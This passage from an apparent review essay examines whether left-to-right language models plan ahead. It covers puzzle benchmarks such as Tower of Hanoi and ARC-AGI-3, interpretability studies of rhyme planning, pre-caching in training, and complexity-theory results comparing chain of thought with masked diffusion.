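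Planning by writing out reasoning takes a lot of computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The conventional planners had one processor core and up to 30 minutes per task, and they typically finished within seconds.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models break down once puzzles become complex enough. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although those puzzles required longer answers.

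The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. A simple rule generates every move. The player moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only other legal move in between. Finding this plan takes no search or lookahead, so a large Tower of Hanoi mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake.

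*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that long move lists can exceed the limits on a model's output. It also applies the error-compounding formula that LeCun used against left-to-right models. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has about a 37% chance of producing a flawless 10,000-token answer, but at 99.9% the chance falls below 0.005%. A tiny error rate can therefore cause a sudden collapse in accuracy. The *Comment* does not treat such failures as inevitable, since models can recognise and adapt to their limits.

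Apple's own results also suggest that execution was the problem. Giving the models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not improve their performance. In case the models already knew that procedure, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and again saw no improvement. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a more fundamental weakness in carrying out logical steps. They may be right, but difficulty finding a plan can't explain why the models failed when they were given one.

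The objection to another of their puzzles, River Crossing, is more damaging. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there too. The Apple study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which are impossible to solve, and scored every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. So the impossible puzzles don't account for all the failures, but the results on them aren't evidence about planning.

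*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles. Models still had trouble at about eight disks even when they could solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so output limits were not the only cause. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But if the boat holds four, they can keep sending two pairs across and bringing one back, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much planning the puzzle requires.

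Later models can write out much longer plans. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for a task about operating elevators, longer than the solution for ten disks. This case was exceptional, but it shows that the lengths in Apple's study were not a fixed limit for language models.

### Puzzles with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests planning in a less familiar setting, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then plan a sequence of actions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve every game. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

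When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark…*). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

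The set-up makes a large difference. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second set-up, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows GPT-6 Astra's score and the cost of the whole test at different levels of reasoning effort.

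| Reasoning effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapter (%) | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the model did almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as at the maximum. But it played over many turns, saw the result of each action and could build on its earlier work, so this doesn't show that it could plan a game in one forward pass. On games that both set-ups solved, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

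An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the same dependence on memory. The technology site The Decoder reported that it scored 7.8% on the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI said that when Sol could keep its reasoning, it beat Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%. Some of the rise since March therefore comes from letting models keep their reasoning, although the standard scores also rose steeply.

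In one game, GPT-6 Astra committed to a plan in its notes before acting, as in the Countdown example. It wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of moves for two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize found that with the adapter, at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Scores can also include the work of other programs. In a third set-up that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the patrols, so conventional software did part of the search. ARC Prize gave its first milestone award for the benchmark to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played by writing and running Python. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the same team later won the 2026 competition with 72.56%.

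### What the scores can say about next-token training

These results show that some language models can plan, but they are much weaker evidence about left-to-right generation, because developers disclose little about how their best models work. OpenAI's launch announcement credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which describes its training but not whether it writes one token at a time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that outsiders don't know much about how the system works. GPT-6 Astra is probably autoregressive, like nearly all commercial models, but that is an assumption.

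ARC Prize's *Results* lists one large diffusion model on ARC-AGI-3, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, which scored 0.17%, compared with 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the two scored almost the same, at 61.8% and 61.3%. Both companies built these models for speed, but the models differ in training and probably in size, so the gap on ARC-AGI-3 may not be due to diffusion.

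Models with published designs are better evidence. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both write from left to right, and both improved greatly on planning tasks after reinforcement learning or with written reasoning. But neither result comes from next-token training alone. Park and colleagues added a reward for correct answers, and DeepSeek had already trained R1's base model to predict more than one token ahead. Both models could also write a draft before answering. When Xu and colleagues tested models without a draft, even GPT-5.4 failed on path-star graphs with arms longer than eight nodes.

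## Rhyming verse: plans found inside a left-to-right model

A chain of thought lets a model work out the end of an answer before it writes the beginning. A model may also do some of this inside the forward passes that produce each token, but researchers can't tell from benchmark scores. They have to examine the network's internal activity, and many of them have used rhyming couplets to do so. The second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the words before it have to lead there naturally. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

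### How to find a planned word

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Claude's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. To find out what a feature represents, they read the text that activates it. Some features respond to a particular word, such as "rabbit", and others to something more abstract, such as a rhyme sound.

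For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features strengthen or weaken one another and the final output. The graph describes the imitation, so it provides only hypotheses about Claude. They tested these hypotheses in Claude by suppressing features (forcing their activity below zero) or injecting features from other texts.

### The rabbit at the line break

The main example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, which is its own token, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them.

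When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. The graph suggests this happened because the "rabbit" features had strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable in the middle of the line.

The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and injected "green", which they had found in another poem, at different tokens in turn. The intervention affected the final word only when made at the line break.

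They then injected "green" and "rabbit" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

| Injected word | Claude's second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| Green | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
| Rabbit | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit |

Neither injected word rhymes with "light", so the planned word overrode the rhyme, and Claude still wrote a sensible line around it. One line the paper counts as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" features may represent the animal as well as the word.

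This is strong evidence that a left-to-right model can choose a later word before earlier ones, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems, or Claude sometimes writes without planning ahead. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why a later position reads information from the line break.

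### Planning or looking back

A model that improvises also needs the rhyme sound, but it can look back at the first line for it when it reaches the end of the second. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore defines planning by two requirements. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

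In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where 14 open models store the rhyme. They took pairs of poems that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the model's internal state at one token with its state from the other poem, a technique called activation patching. The table shows the percentage of second lines that then rhymed with the other poem's first line.

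| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break, as Claude had. Five attention heads, the components that move information between positions, produced most of the effect. The other models took the rhyme directly from the end of the first line. This result is compatible with improvisation, since replacing the state at the rhyme word is much like changing the word in the prompt. The test used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be noise.

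Small models don't seem to use the line break either. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B start the next line with that word in 703 of 720 attempts, but it didn't change the rhyme at the end of the line. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

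Jacopin had selected features by the words they make a model write, so this test could have missed a plan stored in another form. Activation patching, which doesn't depend on features, gave the same result. Replacing Gemma 2 2B's whole state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the size of model to which Anthropic's finding applies, not as a refutation.

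### Do the middle words lead to the rhyme?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers to add to the model's internal state:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

In one example, steering Gemma2 9B at a single token near the end of the first line changed how the second line ended. After a first line ending in "wing", the unsteered model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

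To check whether the middle words had adapted, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. In all 23 models, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Completions of steered lines matched the new rhyme about as reliably as completions of ordinary lines matched the original one.

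Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning of this kind in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a line activated partway through the second line and led the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from earlier in the text. Steering the model could change the rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning. But the steered model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme when the middle of the line was written for that rhyme than when it kept the original words.

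A difference between the two tests could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could still get the rhyme from it and depended less on the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes their test more sensitive to small adaptations. Most likely, the coming rhyme influences the line a little in many models, but few select a particular rhyme word at the start of the line.

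### Shorter plans in grammar and code

Planning is easier to find over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3's two smallest versions always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter version usually chose "an" when it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer in time to choose the right verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

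*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) looked for planning in verse and code. It counted a feature as part of a plan only if the feature pointed to a later token and suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token between it and the later one, and made the later token disappear.

Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model had improvised. On 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. One task was to sort pairs by their second element. The model wrote a comma after the list's name in preparation for the "1" that it would write eight tokens later to select that element. When the researchers suppressed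 the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It could also plan, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In one task with a mathematical formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign feature made it give the right answer.

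### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A simpler way to look for plans is to train a probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's internal state. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses probes to predict properties of a whole response, such as its length, before the language model has written any of it. By the paper's definition, the language model is planning if these predictions succeed.

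Hanna and Ameisen object that a model's output can be predictable without any planning, as when a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Ma and Rui's results support this objection. Their probes could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing that state hardly ever changed the rhyme, so the models were taking the rhyme from elsewhere.

Probes can still show how much information a model holds about later tokens in different tasks. Ma and Rui's probes could predict rhymes about eight tokens ahead, but in ordinary text they did no better at that distance than a guess based on word frequency. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on two kinds of artificial data. On sentences from a simple grammar, the models' internal state mostly contained information about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it also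 contained a good deal about later steps, even in models trained only on next-token prediction.

### How next-token training can teach preparation

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star experiments suggested that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to look ahead. But teacher forcing fixes only the tokens the model reads, not what it learns to compute from them. When the model predicts "rabbit" in training, it attends to its internal states at earlier positions, including the line break. The error on "rabbit" therefore sends a training signal back to the line break, which can teach the model to compute something there that will be useful later.

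Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this by treating the weights θ as if each position i had its own copy θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, the full training signal is

Σⱼ Σᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction, while those with i < j train earlier positions to help later ones. Wu and colleagues call the result "pre-caching" when the model computes something for later that doesn't help the current prediction. Their alternative is "breadcrumbs", where what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to be useful later.

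Myopic training removes the terms with i < j to tell the two apart. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later use. If it does as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It must repeat x when the switch is off, and add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A small two-layer transformer does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives, before the input shows whether a later step will need it.

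The model learned to do this through ordinary training. With the switch on 30% of the time, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. It still learned to prepare the sines when the switch was on only 1% of the time, even though about nine in ten of them were then never needed.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the design of GPT-2 and measured their next-token loss.

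| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of what a model this small carries forward. In the Pythia models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened with size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested. This agrees with the evidence that planning is stronger in larger models. However, all the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances.

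*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a third source of such features. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns for one position will also run at others. Rofin and colleagues traced the training of a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had learned to represent squares that made no difference to the next move. Both pre-caching and shared weights had contributed to this, while the training signal from the next move had no clear effect. Nobody has traced Claude's "rabbit" features through training in this way, so their origin is unknown.

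Pre-caching can develop only if preparing for later predictions improves them. On a path-star graph it doesn't, because the Clever Hans cheat already predicts the later nodes. In a poem, the earlier words rarely determine the rhyming word, so a model predicts it better if it has narrowed down the candidates in advance. Poets also choose earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, so a rough idea of the ending helps a little in predicting the words in between.

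A rhyme is much easier to plan than a route or a Sudoku. The rhyming word is only about eight tokens ahead, many words would fit, and getting from "grab it" to "rabbit" takes one association instead of a chain of deductions. The couplet results therefore show that next-token training can produce plans, but they show little about how long a chain of deductions a model can complete before it writes.

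Hanna and Ameisen suspect that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan in ordinary text as well. If a model fails to predict "an" in training, it receives the correct "an" anyway and can go on to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its bad choice, so they expect it to face more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

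## What each way of generating can compute: the formal results

The couplets don't show how long a chain of deductions a network can complete. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, gives part of the answer. Its theorems concern what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whether or not training would find them. A proof that no weights can solve a problem therefore rules out every training method.

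### Sequential steps, parallel steps and search

Complexity theorists ask how the work grows with n, the length of the input. One person needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. A large team can finish in 10 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. Other problems seem to need one step after another, however many people help.

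A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is in NP, but every known method for solving it can take exponentially many steps. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it, and many of the limits below depend on this conjecture or similar ones.

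### A next token that requires a search

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, used SAT to show that a single next token can be too hard to predict. They considered texts that consist of a formula followed by values that satisfy it, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), 1101

Checking such a text is easy, but a left-to-right model has to assign a probability to the first value before it has chosen the others. In this example, 11 of the 16 combinations satisfy the formula, and 8 of those start with 1. If all 11 are equally likely, the correct probability that the first value is 1 is 8/11, or about 73%. With 100 variables, there are more than 10³⁰ combinations to consider.

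Even determining whether this probability is above zero can be as hard as SAT. Take any formula F, add a new variable A₀ at the front, and ask for values that make "A₀ is false or F is true" true. Setting A₀ to false always works, but setting it to true works only if F has a solution. A model that could always determine whether A₀ can be true could therefore solve any SAT problem with one prediction.

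Lin and colleagues prove that no efficient next-token model can do this for formulas of every length, or even estimate the probabilities to within a constant factor. Trained weights can store the results of a huge amount of earlier computation, so the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that SAT stays hard even with stored results, unless their size grows faster than any power of n. Under this assumption, more data or longer training would not help unless the model also became impractically large.

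Generating text in a different order sometimes avoids the search. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes texts that state a number and its two prime factors. A program can write these easily by picking two primes and multiplying them. A left-to-right model must state the number first and then factorise it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. But a different order helps only if the model generates the problem as well as the answer. If the prompt supplies the number or the formula, a diffusion model faces the same search.

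Global constraints cause similar problems. Suppose a program keeps only the outputs of a left-to-right model that pass an easily computed check. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, then for some models and checks, no efficient left-to-right model can produce exactly the outputs that pass.

Lin and colleagues also found that a model can avoid this limit by writing hidden text before the visible text. For example, it can write random values and then a formula that they satisfy. Deleting the values leaves a satisfiable formula that the model never had to solve. Hidden text after the visible text adds no power. A chain of thought likewise has to come before the answer to be useful.

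### How written steps add computing power

A transformer that answers without generating intermediate tokens first performs a fixed number of sequential steps, because it has a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place such models within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how intermediate tokens affect what a transformer can compute. The table ignores constant factors.

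| Growth in reasoning tokens | For n = 1,000 | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Slightly more at most; still not whether a route connects two nodes in a directed graph |
| n | 1,000 | Anything a simple computer can do in n steps, such as tracking a system with a fixed number of states |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two nodes in a directed graph |
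| Any power of n | Varies | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each reasoning token records the symbol the machine wrote in one step, its new state and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there. Because only the latest entry for each place on the tape counts, the transformer can imitate a machine that erases symbols without erasing any tokens. Being unable to delete tokens therefore doesn't prevent a left-to-right model from backtracking in a draft.

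The construction assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It also uses an idealised form of attention and slightly changes how standard transformers normalise their internal values.

Models can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a model allowed about n^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that no model can solve with about n, and that the same holds at larger token budgets. But if P ≠ NP, the number of reasoning tokens needed for the hardest SAT formulas still grows faster than any power of n.

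### Masked diffusion gains speed from parallel filling, not from order

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly analyzed masked diffusion in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*. With enough blank positions, masked diffusion can compute anything a computer can, and its number of passes matches the best parallel running time up to a constant factor. Their construction simulates many processors with shared memory. In each round, the model fills in eight tokens per processor, which record the processor's place in the program, its stored values and anything it wrote to memory. The model can determine whether a route connects two nodes, using a number of passes that grows only with log n.

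Basic masked diffusion needs a lot of space because it never reuses a filled position. A computation with 1,000 processors running for 10 rounds needs about 80,000 tokens. Space also limits how hard a problem the model can solve. With S positions, it can make at most S passes, and each pass takes roughly S² operations because every position attends to every other. It therefore can't solve a problem that needs much more than S³ sequential steps. Yang and colleagues note that left-to-right models have the same limitation.

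They then asked what the freedom to fill positions in any order adds by itself. To find out, they held three other factors equal:

- Both models write one token per pass.
- Neither has a causal mask.
- Both receive the same kind of row of blank markers, which gives the network extra positions to compute in.

Under these conditions, a left-to-right model can reproduce everything the any-order model does by writing each position followed by its content. If a diffusion model fills the four chairs from the seating problem in the order 4, 3, 1, 2, the left-to-right model writes "4 Cal, 3 Ben, 1 Ann, 2 Dee". This takes at most about twice as many tokens and a fixed number of extra layers, and a simple program can sort the names by chair afterwards. Shah and colleagues used this kind of format to teach a left-to-right model to solve Sudokus.

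The theorem doesn't cover a model that must write chair 1 first and has no draft, as in most of the puzzle experiments. It also doesn't show that both models find a good order equally easily. Yang and colleagues suggest that diffusion's practical advantage may come from discovering the order from data.

### What editing adds

Yang and colleagues go beyond both methods by letting a diffusion model remask filled tokens, insert new blanks and delete unneeded ones. This lets the model reuse space, so it needs only enough positions to hold the computation's memory. If the number of positions grows polynomially with n, the model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long they take. These include SAT, which the model can solve by writing down one set of values, checking it, erasing it and trying the next.

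This saves space but not necessarily time, since a formula with 100 variables could still require more than 10³⁰ attempts. Left-to-right systems can also free space by summarising their work and continuing from the summary. Yang and colleagues consider this too contrived for practical training, but the set-up that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 also condensed long histories.

Their editing model solved 99.28% of Sudokus after training on only 100 puzzles, which they compare with 89.49% for Kim and colleagues' diffusion model after training on 1.8 million. But the editing model was trained on a solver's recorded steps, including where to write and when to erase, while the other diffusion model was trained only on solutions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of better training data.

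In a closer comparison, both models were trained on 100,000 graphs to follow the same editing procedure for disconnecting two nodes by removing as few edges as possible. The left-to-right model, which had to list every edit, solved 90.32% of graphs with four nodes but only 0.30% with six. The editing model solved 99.92% of graphs with ten nodes. Yang and colleagues also prove, under a complexity assumption, that no left-to-right transformer of fixed depth can follow every such editing process from a plain list of edits. Neither result rules out a left-to-right model that solves the problem by another method or writes out more intermediate work.

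### Which method can imitate which

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) compares diffusion with chain of thought and with padded looped transformers. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, much as the Tiny Recursive Model does, and padding gives it extra blank positions to work in. Each method can simulate the others. In the table, N is the length of the input, L is the number of layers in the diffusion model, and D is the looped network's width, which grows with log N.

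| Original method | Imitation | Passes | Positions or tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer, T loops, P blanks | Diffusion | T | (N + P) × D |
| Diffusion, T passes, P positions | Looped transformer | T | P |
| Chain of thought, T tokens | Diffusion | T | T + (N + T)² |
| Diffusion, T passes, P positions | Chain of thought | L × T × (N + P) | L × T × (N + P) |

Diffusion and padded looped transformers are therefore equivalent apart from a modest difference in space. Diffusion can need much more space to imitate a chain of thought. For a 100-token input and a 1,000-token chain, it needs about 1.2 million positions. Nearly all of them are used to reproduce the effect of a causal mask, and a diffusion model that has such a mask doesn't need the extra space. To imitate diffusion, a chain of thought has to write out the whole partly filled text after every pass. Imitating a 12-layer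 diffusion model that makes 10 passes over 1,000 positions would take 132,000 tokens. These figures are for the known constructions, and more efficient ones may exist.

Parallel filling is provably faster on some problems. Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,024 times and asks for the final order. A chain of thought can track the cups one move at a time. A parallel method can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. In problems of this type, a system with a fixed number of states reads a list of N inputs. Svete and Sabharwal prove that diffusion can solve all such problems in about log N passes. Under a standard conjecture, a chain of thought with only about log N tokens can't solve them all.

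Parallel filling offers no comparable gain on problems that seem to be inherently sequential, such as general linear programming. Svete and Sabharwal expect ordinary left-to-right models to solve these problems more efficiently, because each pass through such a model takes less computation.

The number of diffusion passes also has to grow with the problem. If it stays fixed, diffusion is no more powerful than a transformer that answers at once. An idealised diffusion model that fills positions in random order and predicts every blank perfectly is no more powerful either, because the final answer might be the first blank it fills, and it would then have to work out that answer in a single pass. Choosing the order in which to fill positions is therefore essential for diffusion, even though a left-to-right model can make the same choice in a draft.

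### From possible to learnable

With suitable weights and a long enough draft to reason in, a left-to-right model could therefore carry out any efficient planning method, including working backward from a goal or abandoning a failed branch. The limits on answering immediately concern problems that grow without bound. Small enough problems fit within a fixed number of layers, so these limits can't explain why a 12-layer network fails on path-star graphs with two arms of five nodes.

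Even if the right weights exist, training may not find them, and both kinds of model have this difficulty. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe in Proposition 3 how hard it can be to learn a chain of steps from the first token alone, and Kim and colleagues showed that masked training can include fill-in problems that no efficient algorithm is expected to solve. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. They add that a number of passes considered efficient in theory may be far too many for a large model in practice.

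The diffusion theorems also assume abilities that training may not produce. Svete and Sabharwal use a planner that always chooses the right positions and can rewrite filled ones, although they show that extra space can replace the rewriting. Their networks have fixed numerical precision and a width that grows with log N, and the position information they receive for each token includes certain quotients and remainders. Earlier work suggests that transformers struggle to learn to compute remainders, so Svete and Sabharwal expect the planning in their proofs to be hard to learn.
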